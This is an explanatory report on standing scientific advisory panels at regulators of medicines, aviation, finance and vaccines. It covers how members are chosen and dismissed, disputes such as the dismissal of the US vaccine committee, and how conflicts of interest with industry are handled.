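# Standing scientific advisory panels in medicines, aviation and finance, and their lessons for panels on advanced AI

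## What is a standing scientific advisory panel, and why do regulators keep one?

A standing scientific advisory panel is a group of outside experts, appointed for fixed terms, with a lasting mandate to advise a public body. The members usually keep their main jobs, often at universities, and meet a few times a year. Regulators of medicines, aviation and finance all keep such panels, and governments have begun to appoint them for advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States they are usually called advisory committees. Federal bodies reported 1,021 of these committees in fiscal year 2023, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview written for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). That figure includes non-scientific committees.

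### What separates a standing panel from its neighbours

*A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) defines such a committee as a group of people with relevant expertise who advise decision-makers, mainly on the basis of research evidence from the natural or social sciences. The definition is based on function rather than name, since "expert committee", "scientific panel" and "technical advisory group" can all mean the same thing. Some of these groups are permanent, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee on essential medicines, which has taken up one question after another since 1977. Others are ad hoc, meaning they are formed for one question. During the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, for example, the WHO convened a group on disinfecting aircraft, which ended once it had published its advice.

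Groux and colleagues report, without testing it, some writers' view that ad hoc groups do better in a crisis and that permanent ones lean towards long-term policy. The case for a permanent panel is partly that it is already there when a question arrives and that its members have had time to learn how the agency works. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia*, a study of how British departments use researchers, warns that constant reorganisation makes it harder to recruit and keep members and lowers the uptake of their advice. Even so, Britain's AI Council, set up in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023 as the responsible department moved to ad hoc advice.

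A stakeholder forum may look much like a scientific advisory panel, but its members are there to speak for particular interests. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), a scientific committee should not represent the positions of outside interests, even if a department chose some of its members for their knowledge of those interests.

An auditor is also an outsider, but examines how an agency has done its work and reports to someone outside the agency. From October 2024 to March 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles conflicts of interest on its committees. It published the results in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). An advisory panel, by contrast, normally answers the agency's own question before the agency acts.

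Unlike a decision-making board, an advisory panel has no legal power to settle the matter, so the official can do the opposite even after a unanimous vote.

### Current knowledge and independence

Regulators keep panels because their staff cannot know everything they need to. The company that develops a medicine or an aircraft usually knows most about it, at least at first, because its own people designed the product, ran the tests and hold the results. The regulator learns of these through what the company files. Nor can the agency employ a specialist in everything that may turn up. In *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising*, an essay based on American experience, Beckler argues that issues involving science and technology have become so complex that in many situations officials have no sound alternative to outside advice.

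Even a panel of specialists may be too narrow. The FDA has two committees that review opioid painkillers, each with 11 core voting seats and, at most, one non-voting seat for industry. GAO found that the agency invited an average of about 29 members to each of their 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. The two committees together have at most 24 seats, so the rest must have been temporary members, experts whom the FDA adds for one meeting or topic.

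The main difficulty in designing such a panel is that the people who know the current technology best often work for the companies that make it, consult for them, own their shares or run research the companies fund. A regulator that refuses everyone with such ties loses some of the expertise it needs, but if it accepts them, it takes advice from people who may gain or lose by the answer. A retired engineer with no shares or clients is easy to clear of conflicts of interest, but she knows the industry as it was when she left. Regulators therefore often have to trade current knowledge against independence.

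American law explicitly allows this trade. An agency may let a committee member with a financial conflict take part if the need for that person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. FDA records suggest that this need is greatest for cancer drugs. GAO tabulated data on 17 of the agency's drug committees from June 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2024, excluding opioid meetings. The cancer drug committee received 26% of the meeting invitations but accounted for 57 of the 123 recusals, in which a member stays out because of a conflict, and 24 of the 51 waivers, which officially permit a member to take part despite one. Per invitation, its members recused themselves more than twice as often as members of the other committees combined.

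GAO does not explain the gap. A plausible reason is that cancer research moves quickly and depends heavily on company-funded trials, so few leading specialists have no ties to industry. The counts may also understate the problem, because they leave out any experts the FDA passed over before sending invitations.

Concern about industry ties can obscure a second kind of independence, from the body that asks for the advice. Groux and colleagues concentrate on this kind, looking at who picks the members, who sets the questions, and who can change the text before publication. A panel with no company ties may still depend on the regulator. Both kinds of dependence matter for [how regulators appoint members](#) and how they treat conflicts of interest, which each have their own rules.

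### Five things that panels advise on

The balance between knowledge and independence depends partly on the kind of question a panel receives.

Some panels advise on single decisions. The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, on subjects from vaccines to tobacco. A committee typically meets in public to discuss one matter, such as a company's application to market a new cancer drug, and often votes on whether the agency should approve it. The FDA considers the discussion and any vote, then makes the decision itself. Because the advice concerns one product on one date, anyone can later compare it with the FDA's decision. The financial stakes for particular companies are also clearest in these cases, which helps explain why the FDA checks members' interests again before each meeting.

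**Future technology.** The Scientific Committee of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a looser task. It advises the agency's executive director on scientific developments that may change what expertise the agency needs. In December 2021 EASA appointed a chairman and nine members for three years. They served in a personal capacity, and most came from academia. Their programme for 2022 included advice on part of the agency's guidance on artificial intelligence and on how climate change affects weather hazards for airliners. They also helped to launch a scheme for doctoral students. No single company's product depended on this work, but it is much harder to tell whether such advice made a difference.

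The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for systemic risk, meaning threats to the financial system as a whole. Its Advisory Scientific Committee gives advice when the ESRB's chair or General Board requests it, and recently published a report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk. In its call for new committee members, the ESRB (2026) ruled out employees of the central banks and supervisory authorities from which the General Board draws its members, but allowed people from the financial industry to apply. The exclusion protects the committee's independence from regulators.

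A panel can also review the regulator's own methods. The US Federal Reserve runs yearly stress tests, which use models to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe downturn. Since 2012 a Model Validation Council has advised the Fed on its programme for checking those models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Model Validation Council* (2024), all six members in October 2024 were university professors. The knowledge gap here is different, because the Fed built the models and lacks independence from them more than information about them. The council's work is close to an auditor's, except that it advises the body whose methods it examines.

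The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes advice on new and existing regulations from its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which works only on tasks that the FAA assigns. The FAA's *Charter of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee* allows up to 30 members, who represent organisations that the rules affect, including aircraft manufacturers, airports, unions and passenger groups. The committee is therefore close to a stakeholder forum and would fit poorly with the British code. The charter nonetheless describes it as offering a "knowledgeable, independent perspective". The members are clearly knowledgeable, since they represent the people who will have to work under the rules, but calling them independent is a stretch. The FAA instead relies on members whose differing interests are publicly known, in the hope that they will check one another.

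### What American law requires

Most of the American committees work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972. Advisory groups had multiplied, and a House committee had concluded in 1970 that the government needed an overall policy on when to create and how to run them. The current text, *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022), covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, unless every member is a federal employee.

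A committee may not meet until the agency has filed a charter setting out its objectives, the official to whom it reports, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The charter of the FAA's rulemaking committee, for example, allows for three meetings a year, about two full-time staff and $302,000. Membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and in the functions the committee performs. The agency announces meetings in advance in the government's official journal, and the public may attend and file statements. The committee keeps detailed minutes. An agency head may close part of a meeting on certain legal grounds, but must put the reasons in writing.

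The Act also gives the agency considerable control. A federal official must call or approve every meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it whenever he or she judges that to be in the public interest. For most committees, the official also approves the agenda. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a committee expires after two years if nobody renews it. Standing committees in the United States therefore often continue through repeated two-year renewals, and an administration can end many of them by letting them expire.

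The Act has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Those rules come from the criminal law on federal employees, which covers experts who serve as special government employees, in effect part-time officials. The Act also exempts committees of the Federal Reserve, so the Model Validation Council has no duty under it to hold open meetings, although the Fed does publish the names of the council's members.

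Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), committees serve "solely for advisory functions" and federal officials alone decide what to do, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The President must tell Congress within a year how he or she will act on a presidential committee's public recommendations, or why not. The Act does not require agencies to do the same for their own committees. Under the British code, scientific advice is likewise one factor among several in a policy decision.

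A standing panel's advice can help a decision go through even when it is not binding. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) gives an example from early 1976, when the US Centers for Disease Control consulted its standing committee on immunisation after a small outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey. The committee first recommended making a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The agency's director, who wanted mass immunisation, then telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose it. All of them agreed or acquiesced, and President Ford accepted the plan. By the end of the year 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to be associated with a higher risk of a rare nervous disorder.

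### Knowledge or legitimacy?

The director's telephone poll looks more like a search for backing than for knowledge, and scholars have long disagreed about which of the two panels mainly provide. The classic source is Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1994), a study of advisers to the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she later described her work as showing how technical advice shores up the legitimacy of public decisions, and how the line between science and policy takes shape in the course of advising. The best evidence on the other side is *Politicians in white coats?* (2018), which draws on a survey of 338 members of 46 UK scientific committees. It finds that the traditional picture, in which scientists simply supply science, "holds up rather well", and that governments rarely steer committees towards the conclusions they want. This finding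 carries some weight, but it rests on members' accounts of their own work, and people who had lent their names to a decision already made might not see it that way. It also does not answer the argument of *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, which does not depend on governments steering panels. To advise that the evidence is sufficient, a panel has to judge whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be the worse mistake, which is a value judgement. Making that judgement takes away some of the neutrality on which the panel's authority rests, but refusing to make it leaves the panel less useful. Regulators may want both knowledge and backing. The Federal Reserve set up its Model Validation Council to improve the quality of its model assessment and also to strengthen confidence in the programme's integrity and independence.

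## Who chooses the members, and who can remove them?

Who picks a panel's members and who can dismiss them strongly affects whether the panel informs regulators or only backs their decisions. Regulators usually ask the public for names, and then one official or a small board chooses the members. Procedures vary in how far the public call limits that choice, and vary even more in how well they protect members from dismissal.

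### Filling the seats

At the FDA, selection starts with a committee's charter, which sets the number of seats and the fields members should come from. According to GAO, the charters of the two opioid committees each reserve one core voting seat for a consumer representative. The committee on anaesthetics and painkillers draws members from anaesthesiology, pain relief, epidemiology and statistics, while the drug safety committee draws them from risk communication, risk management and drug abuse.

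A regulation reproduced in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart E* requires the FDA Commissioner to publish at least one notice a year asking for nominations. The agency published two on 1 October 2026, as part of a drive for more scientific and consumer members. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026), the agency accepts nominations for voting members at any time but promised to look first at those that arrived by 30 November.

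The Health Secretary appoints members and can delegate this power to the Assistant Secretary for Health or the FDA Commissioner. LegalFix's *Section 14.80* lets them choose from the nominees "and from any other sources", so they can appoint someone whom nobody nominated in the public call. Members serve for up to four years, normally on only one FDA committee at a time. The FDA can also add temporary members for a single meeting, so it chooses part of the panel when it already knows which product will be discussed.

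In finance, the ESRB has less freedom. Its Advisory Scientific Committee consists of 15 outside experts and the chair of the board's technical committee. The ESRB's *Call for expressions of interest from external experts* (2026), issued on 20 May, gave candidates three weeks to apply for four-year mandates, which the board can renew for another four years. The new members are to start by May 2027.

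Under the call, candidates should have expertise in finance and its links with the wider economy, and should have researched how banking, securities markets and insurance affect one another. They should also have a doctorate or equivalent, university experience or a strong publication record, and the ability to review other people's scientific work. Under EU law, the experts should also bring experience from outside academia, especially from small firms, trade unions, or providing or using financial services. A trade unionist would struggle to meet the academic criteria, so the committee may well have more academics than lawmakers intended.

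Applications go to the Steering Committee, a smaller group within the ESRB. It records every applicant's merits and shortcomings on a form, and applicants can ask to see the parts about themselves. It then proposes names to the General Board, whose members come from the EU's central banks, financial supervisors and the European Commission. The General Board can approve the names or ask for others, but only from among candidates the Steering Committee has not rejected. A US Health Secretary, by contrast, can appoint people from outside the pool.

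The technical committee's chair is the only committee member who may be employed by one of the General Board's own institutions. The scientific committee has some say over its own renewal. Its chair sits on the Steering Committee, and the chair and two vice-chairs are voting members of the General Board. The three take turns as chair, for 16 months each.

EASA's executive director chooses the members of its Scientific Committee from a list of outside experts, which the agency compiles through open calls. Members serve for three years. Hecker, Asher and colleagues, in *EASA Scientific Committee Annual Report 2024*, describe how the agency judged balance. It drew up an initial list of relevant scientific areas and looked for people who together covered them. It also considered the mix of academic and industrial expertise, the range of scientific views, and candidates' experience with research,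 publications and doctoral programmes. Listing the areas makes gaps in expertise easy to see, but the agency that wants the advice also decides which areas to list.

### Who has a veto?

Written rules may not show who can block a candidate in practice. In *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026), published by the health news site STAT in March 2026, three FDA officials said that the White House now had to approve new committee members. Career staff used to handle these approvals. The officials spoke anonymously, so the claim is hard to check. If it is true, the arrangement may not break the FDA's own regulation, which already leaves the choice to political appointees.

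Richard Pazdur left his post as the FDA's top drug regulator in December 2025, after 26 years at the agency. He told Lawrence that the public should demand that the executive branch's political leadership stay out of selecting committee members. "They should not be chosen on the basis of ideology," he said. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, defended the department's general doubts about the committees by saying that some members had had financial conflicts, including ongoing relationships with affected companies for which they held waivers. Such conflicts are a reason to screen members more strictly, but not a reason for the White House to do the screening. Accountability is a better argument for political approval, since voters can punish a president, but not a career official, for choosing bad advisers. But an administration that screens advisers for agreement will mostly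 get advice that matches its existing views.

In April 2025 the US health department dismissed most of the people who knew how to organise the FDA's advisory panel meetings, so the agency has fewer staff to find experts without conflicts of interest.

Under Commissioner Marty Makary, FDA leaders have also bypassed the appointment procedure by holding public "expert panels" on topics of interest to the administration. Lawrence reports that it is unclear how the agency picks the panellists or checks their interests, and that many panels have consisted largely of people with similar views. FDA officials told GAO that the panels are not advisory committees and that FACA does not cover them. If they are right, FACA's requirement of balanced membership does not apply.

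### Dismissing a whole committee

The Transportation Secretary appoints members of the FAA's Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee to two-year terms, on the recommendation of the agency's head. Members can stay on until a successor arrives, and the Secretary can reappoint them without limit. Under its plan for balance, the FAA allocates seats to each part of the industry according to how many organisations work in it, so a part with many trade associations gets more seats.

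In 2025 the government ended all these appointments. Aviation Week's *FAA Committee ‘Refresh’ Threatens MRO Workforce Initiatives* describes the terminations as part of a Trump administration drive to re-staff federal advisory committees. Former members could reapply, and on 19 September the FAA asked for nominations by 20 October.

The aim was thus to replace the members rather than close the committee, but work stalled in the meantime. A 2024 law gave the FAA until late November 2025 to propose a test that would let military mechanics qualify for civilian jobs. Congress had urged the agency to consult one of the committee's working groups, but that group's members had also lost their appointments. The law also required a new working group on whether high school students could take part of the mechanic's exam early. The FAA should have set it up by 16 May 2025, and its report was due in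 November 2026. Several people in the industry told Aviation Week that they expected to join the new working groups, and industry bodies kept preparing proposals although they had no committee to send them to.

The sharpest criticism came from people with a stake in the matter. In AviationPros' *How Aviation Professionals Can Maintain Public Engagement When Executive Agencies Disengage* (2026), two representatives of a trade association for repair stations, whose executive director had lost her seat, accuse the FAA of retreating from the people it regulates. They also mention, however, that their association and another sent the agency a draft revision of one of its orders in 2025. Industry groups can still lobby without a committee, but they lose a place where manufacturers, unions and passenger groups have to answer one another.

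The most disputed case is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient. The usual procedure for choosing members began with a public call for nominations. The CDC's *Solicitation of Nominations for Appointment to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, for example, sought up to 20 experts in fields such as immunisation practice and vaccine research, or with knowledge of consumers' views.

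In June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory panel and appointed others. He cited the members' financial ties to drug companies, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags*. The Defender is published by an advocacy group that has sought to join the resulting lawsuit, so it is a good source for Kennedy's case but not a neutral one.

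The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, concluded that the new appointments probably broke FACA's rule on balance. Groom Law Group's *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations* quotes him as writing that Kennedy had skipped the "rigorous screening that had been the hallmark" of choosing the committee's members. History of Vaccines' *When Judge Hits Pause* reports that, by his count, only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

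Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, all the new committee's votes, and a January 2026 CDC memo that had cut the list of routine childhood vaccines. The order was preliminary and rested on a finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). Murphy did not forbid the committee to meet, but it no longer had enough members to do so.

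Retsef Levi, one of the appointees, told The Defender that he did not understand how a judge could be qualified to assess vaccine advisers. His worry is fair, but judges are required by law to decide whether a committee is balanced, and they can hardly do so without looking at what its members know. Robert Malone, another appointee, makes a stronger argument in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone). He and his co-author point out that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed two whole scientific committees in 2021, under President Biden, and that a court rejected a challenge to their replacements. The precedent suggests that a mass dismissal does not in itself break the law. It gives less support to Kennedy's choice of replacements, since Murphy objected to their expertise and to how Kennedy had selected them.

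The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that a single judge had frozen "the architecture of the national immunization system". At a hearing on 6 October, Zorn argued that the committee could not resume because the courts might block any new members too. Some of the appeal judges had doubts about the order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

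Experts interviewed by the Guardian held Kennedy responsible, saying that nothing prevented him from appointing new members by the proper procedure, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. On 30 October the government opened nominations, with a deadline of 31 December. Demasi's *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* notes that the announcement didn't specify whether the new members would replace the whole panel or only part of it. By early December Kennedy had seated nobody, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

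### How safe is a member?

Of the American committees covered here, the FDA's give individual members the clearest written protection against removal. The regulation allows removal for "good cause", and FindLaw's *Qualifications for members of standing policy and technical advisory committees* reproduces its examples: excessive absence, breaking the committee's procedures, and a demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice. The list is open-ended, and an official who dislikes a member's views could try to call them a bias.

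The FDA can also get round the rule by abolishing a committee, because members serve only as long as their committee exists. On 30 July 2025 it abolished its committee on arthritis drugs, explaining that the committee had met infrequently and no longer justified the effort and expense (FDA, 2025). That may well be true, but abolition ends every remaining appointment at once, and the agency need not show cause against anybody.

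The ESRB's experts are protected mainly by the number of people who would have to agree to remove them. Its General Board can end a mandate early, but no single official or government controls that board. EASA's members depend more on their fixed three-year term for protection. EASA's page on how it chose them lists no grounds for removal, but a director who wanted different advice could wait for the term to end. At the FAA, neither the charter nor the plan for balance requires a reason for dismissal, and two-year terms did not protect members when the whole committee was cleared in 2025.

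The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires committees to be balanced but does not protect individual members from dismissal. Judge Murphy's order suspended the appointees of Health Secretary Kennedy, but it did not reinstate the 17 experts Kennedy had dismissed. A court can therefore stop a minister from using an unbalanced panel, but the country may then have no working panel.

In *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics*, an opinion article from November 2026, Romanik proposes that Congress write into law the qualifications for the vaccine committee, an open appointment process, and removal only for cause. She argues that earlier safeguards were administrative policies that a new secretary could discard. Her proposal would make a mass dismissal much harder. It would also protect badly chosen members, so the rule on removal would help only if the rule on qualifications worked.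 Neither rule would require a secretary to fill an empty seat.

### What an empty seat costs

EASA's committee started with eleven members. Two left at the end of 2022 for private reasons, and the other nine stayed. Its web page lists ten members, including one who joined later.

The effect is easiest to see in the group that studied how climate change affects flying. It had three scientific members in 2022 and two in 2023, when a doctoral student helped as a temporary member. At the start of 2024 the agency appointed Silas Michaelides to strengthen the committee in meteorology, and the group was back to three. By the end of that year it had produced a review of more than 200 pages. Hecker and colleagues are mostly committee members describing their own work, so they may play down the harm the departures did. But no regulation or product depended on the group's advice, and its year with fewer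 members did little visible harm.

The ESRB keeps a reserve list of candidates who were good enough but did not get a seat. The list is valid for two years, and the board can invite someone from it when a seat becomes vacant. This takes little extra work because the Steering Committee has already assessed the candidates.

Vacancies on a panel do far more harm when the law attaches consequences to its advice. The vaccine committee last met in December 2025, and by November 2026 the CDC had cancelled three meetings. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Because the committee could not recommend it, private insurers had no duty to pay for it. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation in December 2026 could make cover compulsory from January 2028 for plans that run by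 the calendar year, but one made a month later might not do so until January 2029. Some insurers will choose to pay sooner. In some states, pharmacists may give only the vaccines that the committee has recommended, so even patients who pay for themselves may have to go elsewhere.

The committee's recommendations had begun to lose authority before it lost its quorum. By 10 March 2026, six days before Murphy's order, 30 states had announced that they would no longer use CDC recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines, according to *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. They turned instead to experts outside the federal government, older versions of the schedule or their own health authorities. KFF attributes the shift to the administration's changes.

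## How do panels deal with members who have ties to industry?

The FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), normally decide case by case whether an expert with ties to drug companies may take part in a particular discussion. Dismissing a whole panel, as Health Secretary Kennedy did with the vaccine committee, is a crude alternative. The two agencies differ on which ties they allow, and differ even more in how much of the process they let the public see.

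### From the form to the meeting

Standing members of FDA committees generally serve as special government employees, for no more than 130 days a year. Criminal conflict-of-interest law therefore generally bars them from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child, for example.

Before a meeting, each FDA panel member fills in a confidential form. According to GAO, it covers investments, contracts and grants related to the topic and held by the member, a spouse, a dependent child or a business partner. It also covers jobs and consulting, including any still under negotiation, and the past 12 months of related speaking, writing and expert-witness work. FDA staff rely on what members write. Officials told GAO that they do not check other sources, because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant.

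Staff then apply two tests. The financial test is whether the meeting could affect the member's money. The appearance test is whether a reasonable person might doubt the member's impartiality even without money at stake, such as when the member has a close relationship with the company presenting its drug. A member who fails either test can step aside, or the FDA can exclude them, and both count as recusal. The FDA can also let the member take part by granting a waiver after a failed financial test or an authorisation after a failed appearance test. It can justify a waiver by its need for the member's expertise or by the small size of the interest. For an authorisation, it must find that the government's interest in having the member there outweighs the doubt about impartiality.

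At the 17 opioid meetings in GAO's audit, the process led to these results:

| Result | Number | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | 15 | A count in the FDA's yearly report |
| Financial waiver | 1 | The interest, its size and the FDA's reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting |
| Appearance authorisation | 7 | Nothing about the individual case |

The one waiver went to a member of the anaesthetics and painkillers committee, for a meeting in January 2025 about an injection for leg pain from a slipped disc. The member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA decided it needed the member's expertise and that the holding, worth less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property, was unlikely to influence the member's advice. It posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting, so anyone who disagreed could see its reasoning.

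Nobody outside the agency can do that for the seven authorisations. FDA officials say federal ethics rules generally forbid them to publish the details. The FDA's drug centre granted 87 authorisations in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, compared with 51 waivers on its non-opioid committees over roughly the same period, so the public probably never sees most of the permissions it gives.

### What the audit could not settle

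The 15 recusals were about 3% of the 496 invitations the FDA made to members for the opioid meetings. The rate on the drug centre's other committees was 4.8%, or 3.5% without the cancer committee. These rates support GAO's conclusion that the opioid results were comparable with those of other committees. Senators had asked for the audit partly because they suspected undue industry influence on the opioid panels in particular.

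A low recusal rate can mean that few members have ties, or that the FDA screens them leniently. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the agency does not publish how it decides. Until 2019 its website carried guidance from 2008 that set out a ten-step procedure for judging a member's interests. The FDA withdrew the document, intending to bring it into line with a 2012 law that required the agency to explain how it reviews disclosed interests that do not automatically disqualify a member. In July 2025 officials said a draft was under review, but by March 2026 the FDA had neither published the guidance nor set a date for doing so. The health department accepted GAO's recommendations to set a timetable, post the current method in the meantime, and do the same for guest speakers.

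The checks are looser for people who address a committee without belonging to it. The FDA asks guest speakers about their interests but can let a speaker with a conflict appear without a formal waiver, provided the speaker acknowledges the conflict at the meeting. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 disclosed financial interests, such as consulting fees from drug companies. Members of the public who speak need not disclose anything, but in 109 of 137 presentations the speaker made a statement, usually that there was nothing to report. Several said that the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or lodging, so a company can help sympathetic speakers attend even if it cannot get a sympathetic expert a voting seat.

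### Do ties change votes?

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is probably the most cited study on the subject. It compared how members of the drug centre's committees voted with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered 1,379 members, who cast almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014). Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug tended to favour that company, but members with ties to several companies did not. This surprised many people who had assumed that more ties meant more bias.

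One explanation is that a specialist who advises six companies has less to lose by disappointing one of them than someone who works for a single company, and the specialist's interests may cancel out. But the finding is a correlation, and companies may well choose as consultants the doctors who already think highly of their drugs and might have voted the same way unpaid. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of an older National Academies report that Commissioner Kessler requested, treats such prior conviction as a separate problem, "intellectual bias", which will not show up on a financial form.

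The votes that Pham-Kanter studied are also old, dating from 1997 to 2011, and GAO's review of the literature shows that waivers became rarer over those years. Today's committees have fewer members with open financial conflicts, so the study is better evidence of what happens when a regulator lets such members vote than of how biased current panels are.

However, Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on a paper arguing that conflicts have little effect on the outcome of votes. Both findings can be true, because one member in 12 who leans towards the sponsor would change the majority only in a close vote. That member might also influence the discussion before the vote in ways that neither study measured.

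"Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media about her results. She warned that simply counting ties would lose some good along with the bad. A regulator that followed her advice would worry most about experts who work with only one company, and less about those who work with many, even though a long list of clients looks worse in the press.

The rules and the evidence can also miss ties that form after a vote. The FDA's form covers a job that a member is already negotiating, but a company may first approach the member later.

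### When the public's representative has a sponsor

FDA drug committees also include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. Both vote and are subject to the conflict rules. Few of them personally receive money from drug companies. Their ties are mostly through the advocacy groups they lead or work with, many of which accept donations from the industry.

*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. Kanter and Mankowitz took the representatives' names from meeting records, searched online for the groups in which they were active in the year of the meeting, and looked up the groups' donors in annual reports and on websites. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11%, a representative's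 group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. For consumer representatives, the nervous system committee had the highest share, with at least one active in a drug-company-funded group at 89% of its meetings.

These figures are probably too low, since the researchers counted a group as unfunded whenever they could not find its donors. They do not show that anyone's vote changed, but they are worrying because such a tie can easily escape notice. The section of the FDA's form on appearance problems, headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form, and its instructions do not mention advocacy groups. If a representative did report the tie, the FDA may have issued an authorisation, which it would not have published. The public therefore cannot tell whether the agency accepted the tie or never knew about it.

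Kanter and Mankowitz recommend that the FDA rewrite the form, finish its guidance on advocacy groups and publish the authorisations. Publishing the authorisations would help most, because it would let outsiders check the other two changes.

### Industry in its own seat

Regulators can also give industry its own seat on a panel. Its holder is a representative member, who speaks for an interest and is not expected to be impartial, so the conflict rules do not apply. The industry members of FDA committees have this status.

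In April 2025 the FDA Commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts of interest. But Congress requires committees that review new drugs to include someone who represents the interests of drug manufacturers and whose company has no direct stake in the matter under review. The announcement therefore had the least effect on these committees, where companies have the most money at risk.

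Removing the industry seat does little to limit influence, because the industry member had no vote and everyone in the room knew whom that member spoke for. Industry ties are much harder to recognise in a patient representative whose group is partly funded by company donations. Removing the seat makes the committee look more independent, which has some value when trust is low, but the panel may lose the person best placed to explain that a proposed trial is impractical or a manufacturing step difficult.

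At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, the new chairman, Michael Selig, instead chose company chiefs as the first members of an Innovation Advisory Committee he announced in January 2026. By February it had 35 members. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026) lists among the early members the founder of Polymarket and the head of Kalshi, two companies that run markets for bets on future events, and the chief executive of the crypto exchange Gemini. Leaders of the older exchanges Nasdaq and Cboe also joined.

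Several of these companies had business pending before the CFTC. Congress was considering a bill to put the agency in charge of much of the crypto market, including exchanges that committee members run. The agency was also weighing how to police prediction markets, and Kalshi was fighting a Massachusetts case that could stop its sports betting there. If the conflict test for special government employees applied, many members would need a waiver to discuss the subjects Selig had picked them for.

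There are good arguments for such a panel. The technology is new, and the companies know it best. Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, pointed out that Selig can now draw on the expertise of leading firms that the agency regulates. The companies will lobby the agency anyway, and a formal committee at least has to meet FACA's standards for openness and balance. Selig said he would add academics and public-interest members.

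The objection is that the companies already had good access to the CFTC. Bloomberg News had reported that Selig's predecessor pressed staff to speed up their review of applications from Gemini and Polymarket after some companies appealed directly to her office. The other four commissioners' seats were vacant, so Selig had no colleague to balance what he heard, and a few academics on a panel made up mostly of chief executives will struggle to do so.

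Timothy Massad, who led the CFTC under President Obama, told Bloomberg Government that such a committee can produce real ideas or just "give the appearance you're engaging with market participants". Which of these it does depends on what the chairman wants. The committee may be an excellent source of facts about the market, but it is close to worthless as a source of independent judgement on how strictly to regulate its own members, and the CFTC should not present its advice as independent.

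### Europe's stricter line

Under the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, people who currently work for a pharmaceutical company, advise one on general matters or own shares in one usually cannot take part in the agency's work. Holdings in diversified funds are allowed if the person has no say in managing them. Under these rules, the FDA adviser with up to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms would have had to sell the shares or not take part.

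Members with past ties to industry face restrictions for three years. During this cooling-off period, a former employee cannot advise on the old employer's products, and someone who ran a company's clinical trial cannot advise on the drug in that trial. Chairs of the scientific committees may not have had any such role in the previous three years. Shares are an exception, because the restriction ends as soon as the owner sells them. A member could advise the day after selling, but would have nothing left to gain from the share price.

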